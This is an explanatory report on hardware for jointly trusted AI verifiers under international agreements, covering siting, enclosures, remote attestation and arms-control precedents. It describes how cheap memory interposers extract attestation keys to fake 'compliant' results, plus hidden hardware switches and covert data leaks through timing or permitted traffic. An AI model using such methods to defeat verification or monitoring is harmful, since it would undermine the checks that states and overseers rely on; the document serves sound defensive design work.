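# Jointly Held Hardware and Tamper-Evident Enclosures for Shared AI Verifiers

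## What a shared verifier is and why physical access matters

A shared verifier is a machine that examines one party's secret data on behalf of two parties and reports only the type of result both agreed on in advance. It is useful when one party (the inspected party) must show the other (the inspecting party) that it is following an agreement. Handing over the raw evidence would show whether it complies, but in AI that could also expose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and trade secrets. States have the same problem with nuclear warheads, and arms controllers have long worked on equipment to solve it. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual device, an information barrier, which is an electronic or software layer that shields the classified measurement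 and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

The AI version became a practical question in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The same month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international compact with independent checks.

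Suppose a developer has promised to use a computing cluster only to run approved models and never to train new ones. The developer records the model, input and output of every workload. It gives a rival state a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each record as it is made. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but it will not match a record that someone altered later. Two servers, each with eight GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), are in the developer's data centre. From time to time the rival state picks some hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching records to the servers. The servers rerun the computations, compare the results with the records, apply the agreed rules and release one of three answers: "compliant", "not compliant" or "fault". The parties use two servers so that they can compare the answers.

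This arrangement tests the records the developer declares. Protecting the two servers, however well, will not reveal whether the developer has a second, undeclared cluster.

Small machines of this general kind already exist. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a pilot that OpenMined, a nonprofit, ran with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic provided a model, AISI hosted a biology dataset, and the evaluation ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Both organisations acted as if they had secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the need to protect both sides' secrets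 mutual privacy. Developers want to protect their models, and evaluators want to protect their test questions, which lose their value once a developer can train on them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset as stand-ins for these secrets, and only later pilots protected confidential material.

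A more general design, the "auditor in a box", puts an openly available language model inside a TEE. The two parties first write and sign a plan that fixes the inputs, every step of the computation and the form of the output, and the TEE runs nothing else. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask what share of them concern work. The company gets aggregate counts but none of the text. Visitors to the prototype can log in as either party, so it isn't yet safe for real secrets. A deeper limitation for rival states is that the design assumes the TEE hardware can be trusted.

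How far that trust is justified depends on the attacker. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that the OpenMined pilot's approach could be scaled up today for commercial models and other material of low to medium sensitivity. But confidential computing, the industry's name for computing inside TEEs, was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power. For state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre overseen by both sides.

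### Two opposite fears

The rival state in the example fears a false result, because the developer has ample opportunity to alter servers in its own building, and an altered server could report "compliant" whatever the records contain. The developer fears leaked secrets, since servers supplied by the rival state might contain a hidden transmitter or a spare memory chip that a technician later carries home. A false "not compliant" result would also hurt the developer.

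The answers give away little. A choice among three answers carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a thousand checks could reveal about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes. Those few bits could still matter if the rival state could choose pointed questions, which is a reason to fix the questions beforehand. The main routes for bulk theft are physical: cables, radio signals, power lines and parts that leave the building.

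Arms control has separate terms for how each fear is addressed. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, define *authentication* as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. (In ordinary computer security, the word means checking a user's identity.) *Certification* is the process by which the host, who controls the site where the equipment stands, gains confidence that the equipment is safe and neither stores nor transmits sensitive information.

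Certification by the host and authentication by the inspector conflict. To certify a machine properly, the host wants to open it, perhaps with no inspector in the room, which is also the best opportunity to tamper with it. New START, the US–Russian treaty that capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550, shows how negotiators handled this conflict for simple equipment. An inspecting side that brought its own radiation detectors had to send them, or copies, 30 days ahead. The host could then partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and the host stored it between uses. To authenticate the detectors, the inspector did little more than check that they responded to a calibration source. Vavrek and colleagues point out that this included little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering.

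That was tolerable for a neutron counter used mainly to confirm that no nuclear material was present. A server with eight GPUs contains many billions of transistors, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) states that complete physical inspection of modern digital hardware is not currently possible. The paper proposes building the information barrier from simpler analogue parts instead, but a verifier that has to rerun large AI models can't be built that way.

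### Remote attestation

The computer industry has an answer to part of the authentication problem that requires no visit at all. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, lays out the elements, which work in this order:

1. During manufacture the maker fuses a unique secret key into the chip. The maker also issues certificates for the signing keys that belong to that chip.
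2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. The accumulated result is the *measurement*, and changing any of the measured software changes it.
3. The distant party sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
4. The distant party checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the value that the agreed software should produce.

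A server with several GPUs needs more than one such statement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the main processor signs a statement about the software and the GPUs supply their own report. The connections between the chips are encrypted, and a GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain is verified. In the example, the rival state could run these checks on the two servers from its own capital before every batch of records.

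Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is any good, so both sides still have to read the code and agree on it. Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer, because anyone who holds the fused key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid statement for a machine that does not exist. Gloria Z therefore doubts that a treaty partner would rely only on vendors headquartered in the other side's country. Attestation also assumes that the key is still secret, and therefore that nobody has physically attacked the machine.

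### What the 2025 attacks broke

In 2025, three sets of results showed how weak that last assumption is for current server chips. All three involved an interposer, a small device fitted between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Hardware affected | What the researchers achieved | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Reached protected memory and extracted sensitive data | Under €50 |
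| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Extracted attestation keys | At most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys; passed Nvidia's attestation without protection | Under $1,000 |

The low prices matter because defenders of TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a specialised laboratory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a comparable set-up and reports that a hobbyist can carry out the attack with second-hand parts. KU Leuven says that someone with physical access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

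Losing the attestation key is the worst of these results for a shared verifier. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker who has the key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (SGX is one of Intel's TEE technologies) while running the code unprotected. Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated fully trusted and up to date. They then ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation, and they could present an Nvidia statement from a different computer as their own. In the running example, the rival state would receive a valid signature for the agreed program while the developer ran another program that always answered "compliant". The same class of attack could also help the rival state, since a visiting technician with a few unsupervised minutes at the board might install a device that reads the developer's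 records.

The manufacturers do not dispute the findings, but say their products never promised to resist such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. A technical paper from Intel (2026) lists full memory protection against software attacks. Against physical attacks, it lists partial protection of confidentiality, none or partial protection of integrity depending on the mode, and no protection in either mode against an attacker who restores old memory contents. Research designs built on these chips tend to inherit the exclusion. For example, *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large AI models, also places physical attacks out of scope.

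A software update will not close the gap, because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires changes to the hardware. Until then, it argues, machines in tightly guarded places such as cloud data centres resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to install something on the machine itself. Chuang and colleagues report that, since their disclosure, some users of TEEs want proof that a chip sits in a secure location, or accept only chips from an approved list. Relying on a secure location is sensible for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but it fails between rivals because the guards work for the party under suspicion. Rivals need somebody acceptable to both sides to control access to the machine, or a machine that shows when somebody has touched it.

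Physical protection does not make attestation sound by itself. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret that attestation relies on from an older generation of AMD server processors. A locked room still limits the damage from such a theft, because a signature forged elsewhere is much less useful if both parties can see which machine the cable comes from.

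### When cheating stops paying

A determined state will eventually get past any lock or seal, but a shared verifier may not need one that holds forever. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a model of an opponent that will cheat, but only if it expects not to be caught. They had in mind commercial, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure has serious consequences. Under their definition, any attempt to cheat is detected with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor, which designers can tune. The paper's basic cryptographic protocol reaches ε = 1/2, and a version with ten copies of a key component reaches 9/10. They stress that the guarantee does not rule out successful cheating.

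Applied to an agreement between states, the idea gives a simple condition. Cheating is deterred when

*p × C > G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. If being caught would cost the developer's side five times what it stands to gain, any chance of detection above 20 per cent is enough.

If the servers are genuine, random sampling can achieve a high *p* with few checks. For example, if 1 per cent of the developer's records are false and the servers check 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But if the developer has taken over the servers, they will find nothing however many records they check, and *p* falls to the chance that somebody notices the alteration. If the developer used a €50 device that leaves no trace, and the machine was unguarded, that chance is close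 to zero. Guards, seals and tamper-responsive enclosures, which erase their keys when someone breaks in, are meant to raise *p* back above the threshold.

Better seals cannot fix every weakness in this condition. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, a state that values the gain more than it fears exposure will cheat however likely detection is, and a decisive military lead in AI might be worth that much to some governments. An attacker can also practise on identical servers at home and wait until the method works reliably, so the designers' estimate of *p* may be too high. Detection also does less to remedy theft than fraud. A false "compliant" result loses much of its value once the other side discovers the fraud, but a state that steals model weights still has them after it is caught. The developer therefore has reason to ask for barriers that prevent theft, even where a good chance of detection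 would be enough for the rival state.

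## Choosing the site and the size of the protected space

The party that hosts a shared verifier can cut its power, decide which people and spare parts reach it, and listen for stray signals for as long as it likes. It can also take the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says every scheme must assume that a host may one day leave the agreement and seize the site by force, even if nobody expects it. The parties have to settle the site before they discuss locks and seals, because the site determines which side has more to fear. They also have to decide how much to enclose, from a single chip to a whole building.

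### Whose ground

In the running example, the two servers stand in the developer's data centre. The developer's government could seize them within the hour, but it would find mostly the developer's records. The rival state would lose any equipment it had supplied and any secret tests it had loaded. The developer can check for itself that no radio signal leaves the room and that nobody carries out a disk, and if the agreement ends, its data is already on its premises. The rival's main worry is covert tampering, because the developer has years to study the servers and owns the surrounding rooms.

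Putting the servers in the rival's territory reverses these risks. The rival could guard them day and night, so the developer would struggle to rig a "compliant" answer, but the developer would have to send its records abroad. If relations broke down during a check, the rival could seize the machine with those records in memory. It could also eavesdrop through the electricity it supplies as host. Harack and colleagues point out that a GPU's power use, measured a thousand times a second, can leak data even from a machine that uses confidential computing. A developer with serious secrets is therefore unlikely to agree to this site.

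As a compromise, a rival could run a small enclave inside the developer's country, much like an embassy, with its own guards controlling the doors. The host could still storm the enclave, restrict the equipment and staff that reach it, and monitor the signals that come out. A civilian "digital embassy" is a similar arrangement in which a state keeps data in another country under special protection. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* describes a framework from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain that calls for a log of every access request by the host state. Such a log helps against court orders, but it would not prevent the host from taking the enclave by force.

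*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more useful version called a trusted cluster. The inspecting party supplies, secures and operates the computers in an inner space, which lets it guard against tampering. The inspected party controls the outer room to guard against leaks. It blocks unauthorised cables and radio waves (which may require a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops electromagnetic waves), supervises the operators, and checks them for storage devices as they leave. Somebody might bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues note that a developer already runs that risk in its own data centres. The inspected party could still break into the inner space, but it would have trouble doing so secretly.

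How much each side risks depends on what goes into the machine. If a state is showing that a secret military model obeys fairly generic rules, nearly all the secrets belong to the inspected party, which favours putting the machine on that party's territory. If the inspecting party also brings costly secret tests, both sides have secrets that could be stolen, and neither will be happy with a site on the other's territory.

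### The neutral data centre

For that harder case, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre. A third state or an international institution controls the site, and both parties verify and monitor it. Ideally, the host country is not strongly aligned with either party. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves without the consent of both.

The developer would still do its ordinary work, and make its hashes, in its own data centre. A check would go like this:

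1. The developer sends the matching records to the neutral centre in encrypted form, and the inspecting party sends its tests.
2. Both sides review the checking code, although each may keep some of its own data hidden.
3. The neutral machines confirm that the records match the earlier hashes, then run the tests.
4. Both parties receive the result, and the centre deletes the sensitive data in a way they can verify.

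The neutral host could still seize the building, and a third country could attack it. Each party might therefore reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device in the facility that can store data, without asking the other. This protects secrets, but a developer that expects a bad result could wipe the machines and blame a security scare. In the running example, the rival still holds the hashes, so it can demand the same records again on a replacement machine. The parties should agree in advance that a wipe never counts as a pass.

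Harack and colleagues also consider putting far more into neutral centres, including AI development itself. The parties could then use adjacent hardware to check the work, so records would never leave the building, and there would be fewer sites to monitor. A state that quit the agreement would also risk losing the computers it had placed there. The parties could increase their stakes gradually and in lockstep, so that each had more to lose by leaving. This would deter a state from leaving only if the centres held a lot of computing power, because the loss of a few servers would not keep a government in the agreement.

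In their view, the neutral host gains little diplomatic power from the arrangement, and having several centres in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

They think construction could start immediately, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. These problems are harder to solve because two rivals must be able to verify the site. They say no civilian AI data centre could yet withstand serious attacks by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that standard would take years of intense effort. They also say the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether neutral centres are developed or found to be infeasible.

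One reason for the delay, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that both parties would need confidence that none of the many companies in the chip supply chain had introduced a vulnerability, which might take years of joint work to establish. They add that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips. Moving to a neutral country doesn't make the chips more trustworthy, since they come from the same factories. A small neutral host may also be worse at catching one party's spies than the other party would be.

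The parties can inspect a machine at a neutral site themselves, without setting up a new international inspectorate. In a dataset of treaties, AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found that bilateral agreements use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral agreements use institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Its explanation is that two states can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Baker and colleagues add that third-party inspectors may take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of major states. Precedent therefore favours direct inspection for a two-party agreement, wherever the machine is located.

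Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because every inspection would expose unrelated secrets. Distance from cities seems less important. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) doesn't require it, partly because many data centres are already near cities and partly because states could probably shut one down without much collateral damage. A new building has an advantage over a converted one, because inspectors can watch its construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites to make sure nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes.

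### From a chip to a building

Once the parties have a site, they have to decide where to draw the boundary of the protected space. They must inspect everything inside it and monitor everything that crosses it. A smaller boundary leaves less to inspect, but more of the machine's own traffic crosses it.

| What the boundary encloses | What inspectors must check | How repairs work | What can escape |
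|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A design too complex to image without destroying the chip | Replace the chip | Data on its way to memory and other chips; power and radio signals |
| Server | Every board, card and cable in one box | Open and reinspect the box, or replace it whole | Network traffic; power, radio and sound signals |
| Rack or pod | Dozens to hundreds of chips and the links between them | Swap parts under supervision, or leave dead chips switched off | Traffic through a gateway; signals that nearby equipment can pick up |
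| Shipping container | The computers, the shell, and the power and cooling equipment | Return it to a joint facility, or build in spare capacity | The same signals, plus clues to its location |
| Whole building | Rooms, ducts, cables, deliveries and staff | Repair on site under supervision | Traffic on every outside line; anything people carry out |

The chip does the computing and is easy to count, but protecting it alone has two problems. Inspectors can't fully check a leading chip without destroying it, and Harack and colleagues add that nobody can prove two chips identical, so cutting open a sample doesn't clear the rest. A boundary around a server's main processor would also leave its memory modules outside, and the 2025 interposer attacks exploited the connection between them.

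A server-sized boundary includes the memory, and later sections describe enclosures of that size. But large models often need more than one server, and AI chips that work together can exchange so much data that Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record all of it. They suggest the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that handle one job, as a useful unit. Nvidia already sells a rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs. A gateway computer could handle the pod's outside traffic, and keeping the pod at least a few feet from other hardware would make it harder for a neighbouring machine to pick up its signals.

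Repairs are the weak point of a pod, because AI chips fail often and each replacement gives someone a reason to open the boundary. The operator may be able to show that a failed chip is off and leave it in place, but will often want a quick replacement, which an inspector would have to watch. Harack and colleagues leave open how much that would slow a data centre. The burden is much lighter for a shared verifier with 16 GPUs than for a commercial cluster with 100,000, and a broken verifier delays a check without interrupting anyone's business.

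If the protected space is a whole building, staff can repair equipment without breaking the outer boundary, but inspectors have to account for every duct, delivery and visitor. Portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch a few fixed entrances, reduces that work.

The parties can also put one boundary inside another. If a pod and the building around it both have monitored gateways, a cheat has to defeat both to send data out over the network. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest nested enclosures in which rival blocs each design and make one layer. Neither bloc then has to trust the other's layer, although each still needs to know that the other's layer contains no transmitter.

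### Containers with a secret location

Inspection is a particular problem for armed forces, because an enemy that knows where their computers are can bomb them. Harack and colleagues sketch a possible answer, a data centre in a standard shipping container. Both parties inspect the hardware and close the container. Sensors and chips inside send evidence that nobody has opened it. The owner runs the network that carries these messages and hides their route. The owner can move the container anywhere, but must bring it back for reinspection if contact stops for longer than an agreed number of seconds.

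The sensor data could reveal the container's location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, see exactly when the container's sensors registered it, and calculate the distance from the delay. Repeating this from a few different places would give the container's position. Harack and colleagues propose acoustic and electromagnetic shielding, less precise sensors, and some way of blurring the timing of events inside the container. They would also give only agreed software access to the sensor data, after the owner had examined the code. They don't expect any of these measures to be perfect.

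Blurring the timestamps in the sensor log could make the container harder to locate. Seismic waves travel through rock at about 6 kilometres a second, so a log accurate to one second would place the container to within about 6 kilometres, and a log accurate only to the minute would place it to within about 360 kilometres. An electromagnetic pulse travels 300,000 kilometres in a second, so even one-second timing is too coarse to locate anything on Earth with it. Earthquakes are therefore harder to guard against, and a patient rival could narrow the error by repeating the measurement.

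Another drawback is that nobody can repair the hardware without another trip to the inspection site, so the owner has to include spare capacity or accept a gradual loss of capacity. Some military computers may also be too sensitive even for this design. Harack and colleagues describe the idea as highly speculative, but see a possible strategic benefit if states ran finished models in hidden containers and kept AI development in large data centres at known addresses. A state that began to leave the agreement would put its development at risk of attack, but its ability to run existing military models would probably survive, which would somewhat weaken the case for striking first.

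There is no reason to hide a shared verifier, since both parties need to visit it, but it can use a sealed, self-contained shell like the container's.

### The joint inspection site

The container plan depends on a hardware verification facility, a place that both parties have checked and secured, where they examine equipment together. If the developer instead tested a server in its own laboratory and then passed it to the rival to test in another, the rival could alter it after the final check. Reversing the order would give the developer the same opportunity. If engineers from both parties test the server in one room, neither party is alone with it.

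Harack and colleagues mention one possible exception. A random device driven by radioactive decay, which neither side can predict, could decide who tests the server next and when testing ends. A party that altered the server would then risk the other party testing it again. This works only if the tests are quick, cheap, and good enough to find the alteration.

A joint facility still can't reveal a flaw that the manufacturer hid in a chip, a problem the next section covers. The equipment also has to travel from the joint facility to its final site without interference. Aarne and Petrie recommend highly secure tamper-evident packaging for shipments between factories, and the same would make sense here.

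### Digital perimeters and air gaps

Walls are of little use if data can slip through them. Harack and colleagues use the term digital perimeter for a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed, and they describe four ways to make one:

- An air gap removes every connection to the outside.
- Network verification puts devices on the lines to record hashes of all traffic. (A later section deals with these network taps.)
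- A cryptographic boundary encrypts everything that leaves with keys from both parties, so that neither can read a copied file alone.
- A combination uses network verification and the cryptographic boundary together.

All four assume that nothing inside has another way to communicate and that nobody can bring in extra hardware. This is hard to guarantee, and it gets harder as transmitters shrink. Harack and colleagues mention small drones as a way to smuggle them in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for all the traffic of an AI data centre, but leaves open how to detect secret transmitters in the data centre or in the separate facility that would check its records.

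A cheat can also hide data in permitted traffic, for example in the last digits of numbers or timestamps, which look like noise. Far less data can be hidden this way in a shared verifier's output than in an ordinary data centre's traffic, because the verifier has only three possible answers.

An air gap gives the developer the most protection. Couriers can bring in encrypted files and separately deliver keys that only one particular machine can use. An air gap also keeps messages out, which matters if the rival has planted a fault it could trigger remotely. But Harack and colleagues warn that a true air gap is much harder to achieve than it seems, because sound, radio waves and people can all carry information.

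The air gap also cuts off the alarms. Unless the rival's sensors can transmit, which would end the room's isolation, the rival learns about a break-in only at its next visit. Remote attestation and "liveness pings" (regular challenges that a chip must answer within seconds to show that it is still running with its original key) have the same problem. Cameras can record on site for inspectors to check later, as they do at nuclear facilities, but this only helps settle a dispute faster afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that an isolated facility could signal a result with something as crude as a flag that observers watch from far away.

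A cable that carries only a regular "all is well" signal is a reasonable middle course, if the parties design it carefully. Even one freely chosen bit a minute could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four hours, enough to unlock a stolen, encrypted copy of the developer's model. A chain of hashes prevents this by fixing the signal's content in advance. Before any secrets enter the room, the alarm unit generates a long series of numbers, each the hash of the one after it, and publishes the first. It then releases the rest in order at fixed times. The developer can check each number against the one before, so the unit can't send anything else unnoticed. But the developer can't work out the next number, so it can't fake the signal after breaking in, provided that the unit erases the remaining numbers when somebody disturbs it.

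### A choice for the two servers

For the running example, the best site is the developer's own, using Baker and colleagues' division between an inner and an outer space. The records, which are the developer's secrets, can stay in its country. Both sides already know the rules, so the rival has little on the servers for a host to steal. If the developer's government seizes the servers, the rival loses some equipment and learns at once that the agreement is in trouble. This site would also take far less time to set up than a neutral data centre. If the agreement binds both states, each can host a machine that checks its own developers, which gives both a reason to leave the other's equipment alone.

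The protected space should be one rack in a small, free-standing metal room, built new and well away from the developer's main computing halls. Two eight-GPU servers fit in a rack, and a locked cabinet around them would form the rival's inner space. The room should stand on legs and touch no other wall, so that both parties can inspect all six sides. Metal walls block radio signals, and filters on the power line obscure power readings that might reveal what the GPUs are doing. Enclosing the whole data centre would force the rival to inspect thousands of machines unrelated to the check, while leaving two bare server cases in a busy hall would expose them to everyone who worked there.

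Records would enter on one fibre, and the answers, agreed attestation messages and alarm signal would leave on another. The size and timing of each outgoing message would be fixed in advance. When a server failed, both parties would attend the repair, and no part that could store data would leave the room intact. The developer could wipe the records at any time. The rival could erase the keys that sign the answers, so that a seized machine could not keep sending signed "compliant" answers.

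Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that people working on the problem, meeting at a workshop in Berkeley, mostly agreed that a first product would have devices in the data centre and an "egress-limited verification cluster", a small group of computers with strict limits on what can leave. They had not yet published the specifics.

This choice leaves the rival with the larger remaining risk, because the developer's staff, unlike the rival's inspectors, are next to the machine all year. If the rival wanted to load secret tests, or if many other countries had to believe the result, a neutral site would be worth the extra years.

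## Obtaining hardware that neither side has altered

The metal room and the locked cabinet protect the two servers only once the servers are inside, so they can't prevent earlier alterations in the factory, in a warehouse or in one party's laboratory. The parties therefore need a way to buy and check equipment that gives neither of them a secret advantage.

The alteration inspectors fear most is a hidden switch. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, use the term for a covert feature designed into a measuring system to gain an advantage. A server with a hidden switch might give correct answers for months, then report "compliant" whenever a record contains a particular string of digits. Testers would notice only if they tried that string, and even a 128-bit string has more than 10³⁸ possible values. Kouzes and Fuller warn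 that functional tests can show that a system is badly designed, badly made or broken, but can't reveal a feature that responds only to a chosen trigger.

### Who supplies the machine

Equipment can come from four places, and each gives somebody a chance to hide something.

| Source | Who gains a hidden advantage | What they could hide | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | The host | A switch that turns a failure into a pass | Inspectors dismantle some of the units |
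| The inspecting party | The inspecting party | A transmitter, or memory that keeps secrets | The host dismantles some of the units |
| Joint design | Whoever builds the units or handles them last | Either of the above | Each party keeps a reference copy |
| The open market | The manufacturer, its suppliers and any government with a hold over them | Either of the above, possibly in every unit | Anonymous purchases from several sellers |

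Kouzes and Fuller thought the host would most likely supply the equipment used on sensitive items, since this keeps foreign electronics away from the host's secrets. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectors instead design, build and authenticate the equipment, and the host can then certify it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that either way, one party has to gain confidence in a machine that the other already understands, and that inspectors' access to host-built equipment is often very limited.

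MacArthur and colleagues prefer joint development. Engineers from both sides write the design together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each take home an identical "gold copy". Neither side may include a black box, a part that the other does not fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues expect both sides to want almost the same things from the design. It should be simple, modular, open to inspection, and documented well enough for an outsider to build another. The host cares more about what happens to secrets when the machine fails or loses power, and the inspectors care more about tamper-evident features. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about during design, and their main conflict comes later, over who may be alone with the finished machine.

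Buying on the open market has a different appeal, because the maker didn't know what the equipment was for. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that inspectors could anonymously buy their own copy of any mass-market software in the system and compare it with the installed version. Buying AI servers anonymously is harder, because few companies make them, orders are large, and export rules require many sellers to identify the customer. Commercial equipment also contains many features the verifier doesn't need. One American system for measuring warhead material used as many commercial parts as possible, which made it easier to build but harder to authenticate.

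### The last private inspection

Whoever is last alone with a server can alter it after the other side has checked it. MacArthur and colleagues expect both parties to insist on the last private inspection, but only one of them can have it.

In nuclear arms control, the host has the last private access to the equipment before a classified measurement, and according to Kouzes and Fuller the inspecting party never does. MacArthur and colleagues describe the result as a seeming imbalance, in which the host demands total confidence that nothing will leak while the inspectors settle for "appropriate" confidence in the answer. They think reciprocity helps correct this, because under most agreements a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when it becomes the inspector. They also note that either party can veto the design. An AI agreement that checked only one side's developers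 would lose the protection of reciprocity.

A joint inspection site avoids this problem, but short, supervised sessions limit what inspectors can do. Kouzes and Fuller note that a party with a duplicate in its own laboratory can trace signals and make measurements that a brief joint inspection doesn't allow. The party also doesn't have to show the other side its best methods.

### What the nuclear programmes built

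Governments have tried for decades to build a measuring system that a host and an inspector could both trust. The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was an early attempt. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning how the weapons worked. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over six years. From December 1997, a team of experts from all three parties worked on the instruments. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* describes them as similar in many ways to ordinary inspection equipment, including gamma-ray spectrometers and neutron counters.

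The main design, AVNG, combined gamma-ray and neutron measurements behind an information barrier. When it measured unclassified items, it could show the inspectors much more of the data, so they could see it working properly. *AVNG authentication features* adds that the inspectors would understand the system's design, and that the order of the measurements would be random. A random order makes it harder for a host to prepare a false answer for a particular item.

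Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's side of the Trilateral Initiative, later listed authentication of the instruments among the unresolved issues, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, an account from VCDNP, a Vienna disarmament centre. If one party opened the equipment to authenticate it, the others had less reason to trust it afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues say that the AVNG project explored some of the issues of joint development but was not itself a true joint development. In *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, Karpius and Williams (1999) had already complained that most such measuring systems treated authentication as an afterthought, which caused serious practical problems. They wanted designers to give it the same weight as secrecy from the start.

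The UK–Norway Initiative came closer to doing so. It began in 2007 and was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them tried to work together on verifying disarmament. The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each then built its own prototype (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). A germanium detector recorded gamma rays, and an electronic unit compared their energies with those of the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data.

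The engineers used standard parts and divided the unit into modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for another, then take the removed one away and check it thoroughly. After a measurement, they could check every module except the one that processed the data, because it might still hold secrets. A shared AI verifier could follow the same rule, although far more of its parts store data.

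Both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise in Norway, in which the British played inspectors and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the core of a bomb. The host supplied all the equipment used inside the mock weapons plant. The inspectors did not authenticate it, so the exercise did not test whether a dishonest host could have rigged it.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a later exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, in which the countries swapped roles. The British hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made. Without this information, the Norwegian inspectors couldn't rule out that the host might fool the detector from outside, and they never found a suitable plan for using it. For a shared verifier, this suggests that the rival will need drawings of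 the room's power, cooling and cabling as well as of the servers.

In autumn 2012 the team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. The device had to determine whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. The team then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 against internationally recognised samples. They also wrote two versions of the software, one in the high-level language Ada and one in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which was easier to authenticate.

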